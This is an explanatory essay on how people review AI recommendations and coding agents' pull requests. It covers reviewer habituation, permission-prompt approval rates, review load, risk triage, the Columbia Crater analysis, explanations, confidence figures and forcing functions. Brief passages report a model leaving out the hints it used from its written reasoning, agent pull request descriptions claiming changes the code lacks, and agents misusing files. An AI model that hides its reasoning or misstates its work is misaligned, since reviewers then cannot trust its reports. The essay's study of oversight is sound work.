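People stop attending to a screen they have seen many times. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings, and activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a warning appeared.

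Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for a similar change in code review. They compared the early and late reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests in public GitHub projects during seven months of 2025, a total of 11,429 reviews. Approvals rose from 30.1% of early reviews to 36.8% of late ones. Between the first and last tenth of reviews by experience, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on particular lines of code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

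Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than justified trust does, because reviewers commented less as they approved more. That argument is weak because good code also needs fewer comments, and the companies behind the agents updated them during 2025, so better agents could have produced the same pattern. Stronger evidence for habit is that a reviewer's own experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did. If the agents had simply improved, the date should have mattered more. But experience can also justify trust, since reviewers learn which tasks an agent does well and teams learn to give it those tasks. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality and say that they cannot rule out real improvement. Planting errors in the code could separate the two explanations, since reviewers whose trust was justified would still catch them.

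Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones, although they described much the same checks for both. This is compatible with the logs, because initial distrust can fade with practice.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

Approval requests are most frequent while a coding agent is working, because the agent often stops to ask permission before it changes a file or runs a command. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners about these prompts and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click every ten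 seconds defeats the purpose of a fast assistant.

They also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission prompts. The figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since many prompts are only for reading a file or running a test, and 77% of respondents said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) traces 105 of 290 public reports of agents misusing files partly to the user's review. In 80 of those 105, the user had approved actions automatically.

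Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which Yan asked 113 people to supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote rules beforehand. The rules blocked less of the agent's overreach than either alternative, even though writing them in advance should give people more time to think. People set most of their rules to "ask", which prompted them to decide when an action came up, and they then explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

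### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest record of how volume affects review. It studies a mid-sized business software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and no company employee took part in the analysis.

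The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, the researchers compared the change in developers' output after they adopted an AI tool with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their cautious estimate is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

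| | Early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, company-wide | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with only silent approval | about 50% | about 50% |
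| Pull requests with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

If the shares and the volume are measured from roughly the same date, people commented on about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before (3.1 × 21 / 39), so the company got more written human review in total. Over the same period, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold (3.1 × 32 / 11).

Asking people to review more roughly doubled the typical reviewer's silent approvals, but that reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout the period. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but it would be surprising if careful reading had doubled while comments stayed level.

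Pull requests that still received written human comments didn't move faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure rose to 114 hours at its worst and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays shrank because more work was merged without those comments.

### Why flat merge and revert rates prove little

The company's merge and revert rates alone would not have alerted a programme leader to a problem. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-authored pull request than to open a new feature.

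He and colleagues read these results only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The merge rate records what reviewers let through, so it can't show whether their standards have fallen. The revert share is a better sign because it reflects what happens after the merge, but the rapid growth in pull requests dilutes it. Reverts increased, though more slowly than pull requests overall. The company also decided which pull requests to label as AI-authored, and it may have used AI for its safer changes.

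Neither rate includes outages, faults that nobody has noticed, or code that will be hard to change in two years. Before anyone reverts a change, somebody has to notice a fault and trace it to that change. If fewer people read the code, both steps may take longer, so worse review could keep the revert rate low for a while.

The records also give some reason to doubt that people review AI's work less carefully than other work. The researchers compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was set, the labelled ones were just as likely to receive a human review, received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. Rahman and colleagues cite a similar result from public projects, where AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review. Review at this company seems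 to have decreased for all pull requests, which points to workload more than to greater trust in AI. But by the end about 90% of pull requests carried the AI label, so few others remained for comparison.

This is one company, with generous budgets and many new code repositories, which are the easiest places to use AI tools. A company with older code might see a smaller increase in output and put less strain on its reviewers, or the same strain might do more harm.

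### What counts as a human review

Counts of reviews in public projects can be misleading. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by coding agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Some 61% received no review, but this reflects the projects more than the agents. Within projects that had pull requests from both agents and people in the sample, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of those written by people.

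By Duma and colleagues' counts, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests in those shared projects and 31% of the human-written ones. But about 26% of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on human-written pull requests. The remaining comments also include remarks like "thanks" and "looks good to me", which the researchers could not reliably separate from real criticism.

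An organisation that counts a pull request as reviewed whenever a person has written on it will count some people who were only directing the agent as reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar problem in later data, where developers prompted an agent and then approved its work.

### What reviewers say about the load

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers, most of them with heavy review loads, and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those surveyed, 56% said keeping up with the volume and pace of review had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, and 22% said it had become easier.

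Respondents mostly blamed large changes and pressure to hurry. About 60% saw oversized pull requests more often than before, and 13% saw them less often. Pressure to review faster had grown for 42% and eased for 13%. One interviewee said of authors in a rush that "they want an approval, they don't want a review". Reviewing less thoroughly than they wanted had become more common for 47% and less common for 19%. Review left 56% feeling more drained than before, and 53% had less patience and focus for it.

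The move towards design and intent that most respondents reported has two causes. Automated tools remove many small faults, which leaves reviewers more room for larger questions. Reviewers also have to work out what a change is for, because authors sometimes don't know. More respondents spent extra effort checking that a pull request solved the right problem (56% against 15%). Authors also seemed to discuss design less in advance. In the paper's table, 44% agreed with this and 20% disagreed, but the text gives 56% and 15%, the table's figures for the previous question.

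In the survey, 47% of respondents said they now see fewer descriptions that lack the context they need, while 20% said they see more. Models write descriptions easily, but several interviewees complained that these leave out why the author made the change.

None of the survey's four measures of AI review was associated with an easier review queue, and developers who used AI review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up. The most likely reason is that people with the longest queues turn to AI first, so we can't conclude from the survey that AI review doesn't help. Of those who used it, 78% thought it had made their reviews better and 68% thought it had made them faster. Both could be true while the queue keeps growing, if code authors speed up as much as reviewers do.

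When asked which two practices had helped most, 27% of respondents chose having authors review their own changes before submitting them, by hand or with AI. Another 26% chose telling reviewers more about the author's intent, and 19% chose writing down unwritten knowledge about the code. Only 11% chose blocking pull requests above a certain size, and 11% chose assigning more people or hours. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not measure whether any practice let fewer faults through. People answering as reviewers would also be expected to prefer practices that give the work to authors, but the arithmetic in the worked example supports their opinions.

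### The worked example at three times the volume

If the assumed company's monthly volume grew from 1,000 recommendations to 3,100, as pull requests did in He and colleagues' case, and 4% were still wrong, it would have 124 errors a month. At the assumed 20 minutes each, full reviews would take 1,033 hours, up from 333. If review hours grew by half, as the number of reviewers did in the real company, reviewers would have 500 hours, or just under 10 minutes for each recommendation.

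Nobody has measured how halving review time affects such a catch rate. If the rate falls from 70% to an assumed 40%, reviewers catch about 50 errors and miss about 74, up from 12. The larger volume alone would have raised the misses to 37, and the lower catch rate doubles that.

The company's dashboard would barely show this. If the false challenge rate stays at 5%, the share of recommendations that reviewers stop falls only from 7.6% to 6.4%, but the share of approved recommendations that are wrong doubles from 1.3% to 2.6%.

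If authors check their own work first and remove half of the errors, reviewers who catch 40% of the remaining 62 will miss 37. They would miss the same number if the company restored the 70% catch rate at full volume. Removing half is an optimistic assumption, and errors that survive the author's check may be harder to find.

### Triage by risk

The company could also stop giving every recommendation the same 10 minutes. Reviewers already vary their attention informally. Among survey respondents who answered questions about managing attention, 57% said they were selective about what they looked at within a pull request, and 36% assessed its risk to decide how closely to look. Reviewers used to decide this partly by who the author was. One interviewee told Newman and colleagues that this no longer works, because a trusted colleague may be submitting code that an agent wrote, so every change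 needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

A formal version of triage uses a model to score how likely each change is to cause trouble. In 2025, Meta's engineers described one such model, a language model trained to predict whether a change would cause a serious production incident. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a workflow called RADAR that reviews and merges eligible changes of low to medium complexity without a person, and sends riskier ones to human reviewers. RADAR combines eligibility rules, a risk score, a review by a language model, and fixed automatic checks.

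With 500 hours, the assumed company could give a full 20-minute review to about 1,500 recommendations, or 48% of the total. How useful those reviews are would then depend on how many of the 124 errors are in the recommendations reviewed.

| One month, assumed numbers | Errors caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 recommendations, full review of all | 28 of 40 | 12 |
| 3,100, hurried review of all | 50 of 124 | 74 |
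| 3,100, full review of 1,500 chosen at random | 42 of 124 | 82 |
| 3,100, full review of 1,500 that include 80% of the errors | 69 of 124 | 55 |
| 3,100, full review of 1,500 that include every error | 87 of 124 | 37 |

If a full review catches a share *c* of errors and a hurried one catches *h*, triage catches more than hurrying every review when the fully reviewed group contains more than *h* / *c* of all the errors. At the assumed rates, that threshold is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. Random selection would put 48% of the errors in the group, so a score only modestly better than chance would be enough.

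Triage also makes errors more common in the queue people review. With a score that captures 80% of the errors, 6.6% of the recommendations in the assumed company's queue are wrong, compared with 4% without triage. At the assumed full-review rates, about half of all challenges would be justified. If Wolfe's results carry over, reviewers should also miss a smaller share of the errors in their queue.

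Meta reports that RADAR has merged hundreds of thousands of changes, with a revert rate one-third that of other changes and a rate of "PI", apparently production incidents, one-fiftieth as high. It also reports that the workflow reduced the median time to close a change by over 330%. A time can't fall by more than 100%, so this presumably means that changes reviewed by people took several times as long.

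These comparisons don't show that automated review is safer than human review. RADAR sends the riskier changes to people, so the changes it handles should fail less often even if its reviews add nothing. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* offers better evidence. It reports that when Meta raised the risk limit for eligible changes from the 25th percentile to the 50th, more changes went through without a loss of safety. A fairer test would send a random share of the eligible changes to human reviewers and compare the two groups.

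Triage fails when the score rates a dangerous change as safe, because nobody then reviews it. In the assumed company, the score that captures 80% of the errors misses 25, which are among the 1,600 recommendations that nobody reviews. A score trained on past incidents will tend to miss kinds of error that haven't yet caused an incident. It also gets little correction, because the company learns about unreviewed errors only when something breaks.

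The company can have people fully review a random sample of the low-risk group, but errors are about as rare there as among approved recommendations. Reviewers who check 100 items a month and catch 70% of the errors would find around 13 in a year. That is enough to estimate roughly how many errors the score misses, but not to track month-to-month changes.

A likelihood score also leaves out how much harm an error would do. Replacing 10-gauge wire with 12-gauge in the heat pump's plan changes one digit, and a model that has learned to associate errors with large, complicated changes might rate it as routine. A fixed rule that sends every change in wire size to a person would catch this error regardless of its score, but it would also cause some unnecessary reviews.

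## What a reviewer needs in order to understand a recommendation

A reviewer who has 20 minutes can still approve a wrong recommendation if the material they're given doesn't show why it might be wrong. More information doesn't always help, because people can miss the importance of a warning they read, or leave it out when they summarize a report for someone senior. Both happened in the review of damage to the space shuttle Columbia.

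### The Crater analysis

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes how engineers judged the damage while the shuttle was in orbit. Analysts at Boeing estimated the foam's size and speed from film of the launch, and their estimates later proved remarkably accurate. They entered the figures into Crater, an equation that predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles:

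*p* = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*₁^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *ρ*₂^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the damage, and *L*, *d* and *ρ*₁ are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating, and *S* and *ρ*₂ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had fitted the equation to impact tests with small pieces of debris.

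| | Crater's validated range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests, but its density and speed were within range, so a reviewer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong. The equation produces a depth for a 6-inch object just as it does for a 1-inch one, with no warning that the larger size is outside the tested range.

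Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the airframe to the heat of re-entry. The engineers discounted this prediction because Crater had overestimated damage in tests and ignored a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. Both reasons were sensible for small debris, but nobody had tested whether they held for debris this large. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it here, but he did not consult Boeing's more experienced analysts in California.

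On 24 January the team briefed the engineers supporting the mission and stressed how much was uncertain. One slide gave the difference in volume, but only in its last line, under a title saying that the test data indicated "conservatism". An hour later a manager, Don McCormack, summarised the 40-minute briefing for the mission's senior managers in about three minutes, without the slides. He called Crater the "official evaluation tool" and mentioned uncertainty about the foam's size and where it had hit, but not that the foam was far outside the tested range. Nobody asked a technical question. The minutes did not mention the foam strike.

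Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. According to the findings reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the foam had made a hole in the wing's leading edge. The leading edge is made of a different material from the tiles, so a perfect report on the tiles would not have identified the fatal damage. But the engineers had also assessed the leading edge, using a similar equation fitted to tests with ice. It predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one scenario had the foam striking at 21 degrees. They judged that foam would not get through because it is lighter than ice. The engineers wanted the wing photographed from the ground or from space, but managers did not pursue this. A clear account of these guesses would have strengthened the engineers' case.

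McCormack could have given such an account in three minutes by saying that Crater predicted damage right through the tile, that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests, that the engineers believed, but had not shown, that the dense layer would stop it, and that photographs would reveal where the foam had hit.

### Five things to know about a recommendation

Crater was a one-line empirical equation whose form people chose, not a learned model. The case still applies because a learned model can also produce a precise answer far outside the range of its data without any sign that it has done so. Its users can also mistake a good record on one kind of problem for general reliability, as the engineers did when they relied on Crater's reputation for overestimating damage.

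Anyone with a list of Crater's limits could have checked whether the foam was within its tested range. Learned models are harder to judge in this respect, because nobody can write such a list for a model trained on billions of lines of text and code. Reviewers have to rely more on how the model has done on similar work.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Crater in January 2003 | A coding agent's pull request |
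|---|---|---|
| What the model was built on | Tests with small debris on single tiles | Mostly other organisations' code |
| Whether this case is within that range | No, by a factor of 400 in volume | Whether the agent has worked on this part of the product before |
| How wrong it has been on similar cases | Unknown, as nobody had tested large debris | The share of its earlier changes here that people rejected or undid |
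| What it was not told | Where the foam had hit, and the tile's dense layer | Unwritten project knowledge, such as why an odd piece of code exists |
| What would change its answer | Photographs of the wing | A test that fails if the agent has misunderstood the request |

The last two matter most when the reviewer has information the model lacks. If Gass's heat pump tool had displayed its assumption that the outdoor unit was the whole load, even a less experienced designer might have remembered the indoor unit connected to it.

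### What NASA now requires analysts to report

NASA developed its *Standard for Models and Simulations* partly in response to the Columbia findings. The current edition, NASA-STD-7009B (2024), requires analysts who use a model outside its permitted uses or tested range to attach a warning to the results. The warning must state which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this may affect the results. Under this rule, the Crater prediction would have carried a warning that included the factor of 400.

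Analysts who report to decision makers must include an estimate of uncertainty, either as a number or in words. If they have no estimate, they must say so clearly, so that decision makers don't mistake its absence for confidence. Analysts must also explain how they estimated the uncertainty, report what technical reviewers found, and describe the relevant training and experience of the people who built and ran the model. With that description, managers in January 2003 would have known that the analyst had used Crater only twice before.

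The standard addresses the five questions fairly well. Its assessments cover where the model's data came from, how well the model has matched the real system, whether it suits the proposed use, and how sensitive its results are to changes in the inputs. Sensitivity analysis is the most useful of these for showing what would change the answer. An analyst varies one input at a time. If a small change in the angle of impact turns a safe result into a dangerous one, people should measure the angle before they rely on the result.

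The standard has weaknesses. It requires analysts to report the model's score on each assessment but sets no minimum. Each NASA programme decides whether the standard is mandatory and may drop requirements with approval. The standard recommends, but does not require, that analysts report dissenting technical opinions. Applying it can also produce a lot of paperwork. It has 43 requirements, and NASA's (2026) draft handbook for applying it has 175 pages. Managers who receive all the paperwork could miss the important line, as earlier managers missed the last line of a slide.

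### Whether explanations help

A learned model can also give reasons for its recommendation, but experiments mostly show that bad reasons don't lead reviewers to reject the advice.

Bansal and colleagues ran one of the largest tests, published as *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). Online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, some saw an AI model's recommendation and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted phrases that supported the recommendation for the reviews, and short written arguments for the exam. Each condition of each task had about 100 people. The researchers chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as people, so following it blindly would not produce a high score.

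When judging beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the model was right 84% of the time. People who saw the model's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. On both beer reviews and exam questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average doesn't show.

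Book reviews were a partial exception. When the model was wrong, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and may have learned to distrust the model. People preferred explanations written by a human expert to the model's, but the expert's explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. A company that asks reviewers which explanations they like may therefore choose ones that don't help them judge recommendations more accurately.

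These workers spent about 17 seconds on each review and a minute on each exam question, and learned immediately whether they were right. Engineers have more time but rarely get that feedback, so the effects may differ in size for them. The direction is probably the same, since a well-written argument for a wrong design can persuade an engineer too.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, offer a reason for such disappointing results. In earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who didn't want to do the task had little reason to check the explanation either. If an explanation made checking much easier, people should follow wrong advice less often.

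"Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making" reports five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Mazes suit this research because a route can be hard to find but easy to follow once someone has drawn it. In easy mazes, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong answers. In harder mazes, people who received explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who received only the AI's prediction. The reduction was larger when the explanation was easier to understand.

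People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer paid more. Beck and colleagues' bonus had no such effect, perhaps because only the top tenth of workers could earn it. Neither experiment's incentives resemble those of a salaried reviewer. Vasconcelos and colleagues also used a task with an exact answer that anyone can verify. Engineers can check a wire size this way, but not whether a software design will still make sense in five years.

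### Explanations written by language models

Language models make explanations easy to produce. In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model whether it was right or wrong, as Bansal and colleagues also found. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Both give readers a way to check the answer, though the contradictions are unintentional.

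A model's written explanation may also leave out what produced its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should still check a model's reasons rather than treat them as a record of how it reached its answer.

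Summaries of code changes have a similar problem. In 2026 Jingzhi Gong and colleagues compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by coding agents. They found a serious mismatch in 1.7%, most often because the description included a change that the code did not contain. Developers accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. The acceptance rate may have been lower because developers noticed the mismatch or because the code was worse.

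That rate is low, but it counts only contradictions. An accurate summary can still leave out an unrequested edit to another file or the reason for the change. A summary helps reviewers decide where to start reading, but if they approve a change based on the summary alone, they have reviewed only the agent's account of its work.

### When a check is worth its cost

These results fit a simple rule. Checking a recommendation pays when

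*t* < *w* × *c* × *H*

where *t* is the cost of the check, *w* is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *c* is the chance that this check finds the error, and *H* is the loss avoided by finding it. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe people weighing costs and benefits in roughly this way, without putting it in this form.

In the heat pump example, suppose 4% of a model's wiring plans specify a wire that is too thin, and a reviewer finds 90% of these errors by comparing the wire with the rating on the unit's label and the electrical code. Suppose also that each missed error takes an electrician 15 hours to fix, because the cable is inside a wall. The check is then worth up to 0.04 × 0.9 × 15 hours per plan, or about 32 minutes.

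| What comes with the plan (assumed numbers) | Time to check | Chance of finding the error | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the reviewer must find the manual and the code | 40 minutes | 90% | 32 minutes |
| A fluent paragraph explaining the choice of wire | 5 minutes | 10% | 4 minutes |
| A photograph of the label and the relevant row of the code | 3 minutes | 90% | 32 minutes |

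Checking the photograph of the label is the only check worth the reviewer's time, because the photograph contains the information that can prove the model wrong. The model's written explanation is quick to read but rarely reveals the error, because it repeats the model's reasoning. The reviewer needs the photograph itself rather than the model's transcription of the label, since a model that misreads the rating will repeat the mistake in the transcription.

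The 40-minute check is worthwhile once an error loses more than about 18.5 hours of work on average. If one undersized wire in a thousand eventually caused a fire that did as much harm as 5,000 hours of lost work, the average loss would rise from 15 hours to 20, enough to justify the check.

The same rule shows why reviewers need better evidence as models improve. Suppose the assumed company's reviews take 20 minutes each, with its usual catch rate and false challenge rate, and each false challenge takes an hour to settle. If 4% of recommendations are wrong, reviewing all of them saves time overall when the average error would lose the company more than about 14 hours. If the model improves until only 1% are wrong, the threshold rises to about 55 hours. Evidence that cut each review to 5 minutes without lowering the catch rate would reduce the threshold to about 19 hours.

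Each of the five questions relates to a term in the rule. A reviewer who knows that a case is outside the model's range will have a higher estimate of *w*. Knowing what the model was not told shows the reviewer where to look, which raises *c*. Knowing what would change the answer can reduce *t*, because the reviewer can go straight to that fact.

People can also get *H* wrong. The Columbia board reports that on 21 January Linda Ham, who chaired the managers' meetings, told colleagues that the foam strike did not matter for the current mission, since "there is not much we can do about it". If that were true, photographs would have had no value for that crew, however likely the damage. But after the accident NASA studied, at the board's request, whether the shuttle Atlantis could have rescued the crew, and the board considered a rescue challenging but feasible if NASA had recognised the damage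 early. Before deciding that a check is pointless, people should ask what they would do if it found a problem.

The rule also assumes that the person who does the check benefits from it. A reviewer spends the 40 minutes, but another team may have to do the 15 hours of repairs. A reviewer acting sensibly in their own interest may therefore skip checks that would benefit the company. A quicker check reduces this conflict even if the reviewer's incentives stay the same.

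### When confidence figures mislead

Many models attach a confidence figure to each recommendation, such as 90%. The figure is calibrated if the model is right in about nine of ten cases it marks 90%. A calibrated figure estimates *w* for a single recommendation, so reviewers know where to spend their time.

In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the model's confidence figure provided most of the help that people hope to get from explanations. The researchers divided the model's answers for each set of 50 reviews at its median confidence, about 89%. Someone who carefully read only the less confident half would have come across seven of the model's eight mistakes. The researchers first had to correct the confidence figures, because the raw ones were poorly calibrated, a common problem with neural networks.

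Mistakes that the model makes with high confidence are harder to catch. Of 90 participants who said they had used the confidence figure, about a quarter had a cut-off, usually between 80% and 100%, below which they tended to distrust the model. One accepted anything above 85%, and a reviewer who does this will miss every mistake the model makes with confidence above that level.

At the assumed company, the value of reviewing a recommendation depends heavily on the model's calibration. Suppose the model marks 900 of the month's 1,000 recommendations as 99% certain. If that confidence is accurate, those 900 contain 9 of the 40 errors and the other 100 contain 31. Ignoring false challenges, a 20-minute review that catches 70% of errors saves time in the uncertain group if an error wastes more than about 1.5 hours. In the confident group, it saves time only if an error wastes more than about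 48 hours. The company might reasonably skip many of those 900 reviews.

If the figure carries no information and 4% of the confident group are also wrong, those 900 recommendations contain 36 errors. The company would then skip the reviews that could have found most of its mistakes.

A confidence figure can be calibrated on one kind of work and wrong on another, as Crater's overestimates were reliable only for small debris. It can also be right on average but wrong for a particular group, such as wiring plans for an unusual type of heat pump. The figure may cover less than the reviewer needs to know. For example, a model can report 99% confidence that a wire can carry 20 amperes without checking whether the circuit needs 22.

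Language models also express confidence through their wording. Mark Steyvers and colleagues reported in 2025 that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated the accuracy of the answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A team that uses a language model to draft recommendations could therefore have its software add wording based on measured accuracy instead of leaving the tone to the model.

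A company can test its model's confidence figures by fully reviewing a sample of recommendations from each confidence level. Errors in the most confident group are rare, so that sample has to be large. In 300 recommendations marked 99%, reviewers who catch an assumed 70% of errors would find about 2 if the figure were accurate and about 8 if the true accuracy were 96%.

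## Procedures that lead reviewers to challenge a recommendation

A reviewer can have a photograph of the heat pump's label on screen and still wrongly approve 12-gauge wire, because the model's answer appears beside it and looks finished. Review boards, hospitals and software teams have tried to prevent such errors by changing the order in which people see information, who speaks, and what happens to someone who objects. Researchers have tested few of these procedures on engineers. All of them take time, and most lead reviewers to challenge some additional correct recommendations as well as wrong ones.

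### Recording a judgement before seeing the model's

The reviewer first sees the problem and the evidence without the recommendation, and writes down their answer, how sure they are and what would change their mind. Software then reveals the recommendation, and the reviewer keeps or changes their answer and explains why. This is an example of what researchers call a cognitive forcing function, which is anything that makes people think about a problem before they can accept advice on it.

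Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such procedures on 199 online workers. The workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified it correctly 75% of the time. Some saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

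| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps more than tripled the share of wrong suggestions that people corrected, but people with no AI did much better. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people with a forcing step also rejected more correct suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer writing an answer first to a 30-second wait.

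Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. The evidence for this is mainly correlational. People who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. People found forcing steps more complex than immediate suggestions, but average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the two. The forcing steps helped people who enjoy demanding thought more than those who don't.

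Professionals reacted differently in *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), which had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's findings with the image, and eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing them. For the findings on which experts usually agree, those who decided first had a catch rate of 66% and a false challenge rate of 6%, compared with 62% and 4% for the others. With so few participants, both differences could be chance. If they held in the assumed company, deciding first would stop 1.6 more errors a month and add 19 false challenges, so it would be worthwhile only if approving a wrong recommendation does at least 12 times as much harm as a false challenge.

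Radiologists who decided first took no extra time, at about 190 seconds per image either way. However, they changed their diagnosis in only about 5% of the cases where the AI disagreed, although the AI was more accurate than they were on most measures. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. People may defend an answer once they have written it down.

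Laypeople using language models seem more willing to revise their answers. In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026), people answered questions, read a model's analysis and answered again, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%. Some said they had deferred to the analysis as an expert source, so they might also have followed a bad one. In Everett and colleagues' trial, which first appeared as *From Tool to Teammate*, physicians who saw GPT-4's diagnosis before giving their own scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%. The difference was not significant.

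Other forcing steps have done no better. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) showed 214 people an AI's plan for a writing task and the resulting draft. Some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, and others had to consider what would happen if a key step changed. The paper recommends asking about assumptions, but people who were asked did not accept significantly fewer faulty drafts than people with no forcing step, and they were less accurate after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks.

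*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. AI advice biased their judgements, and three forcing steps did not reduce the bias. In *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) found that medical professionals who used their tool made no fewer diagnostic errors, although doctors they interviewed thought it made them more careful.

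The best remaining argument for having reviewers write their own assessment before seeing the AI's is that it preserves their doubts. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who could consult a language model almost never declined to answer, even though its advice was usually wrong. Paying them for accuracy made them only slightly more willing to decline. A reviewer who has already written "not sure about the outdoor section" has something specific to check when the AI gives a confident answer.

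Reviewers can easily record their own answer before seeing the AI's when the answer is short, such as a wire size. They can't write a 500-line change before reading it, but they can write down which files it should touch and how it might go wrong. Nobody seems to have tested having reviewers write down these expectations first.

### Assigning someone to argue against the recommendation

Before the meeting, the chair names a critic and gives that person the data and enough time to build a case against the recommendation. The critic speaks before the general discussion, and the person who proposed the recommendation has to answer each point. A different person serves as critic at the next meeting.

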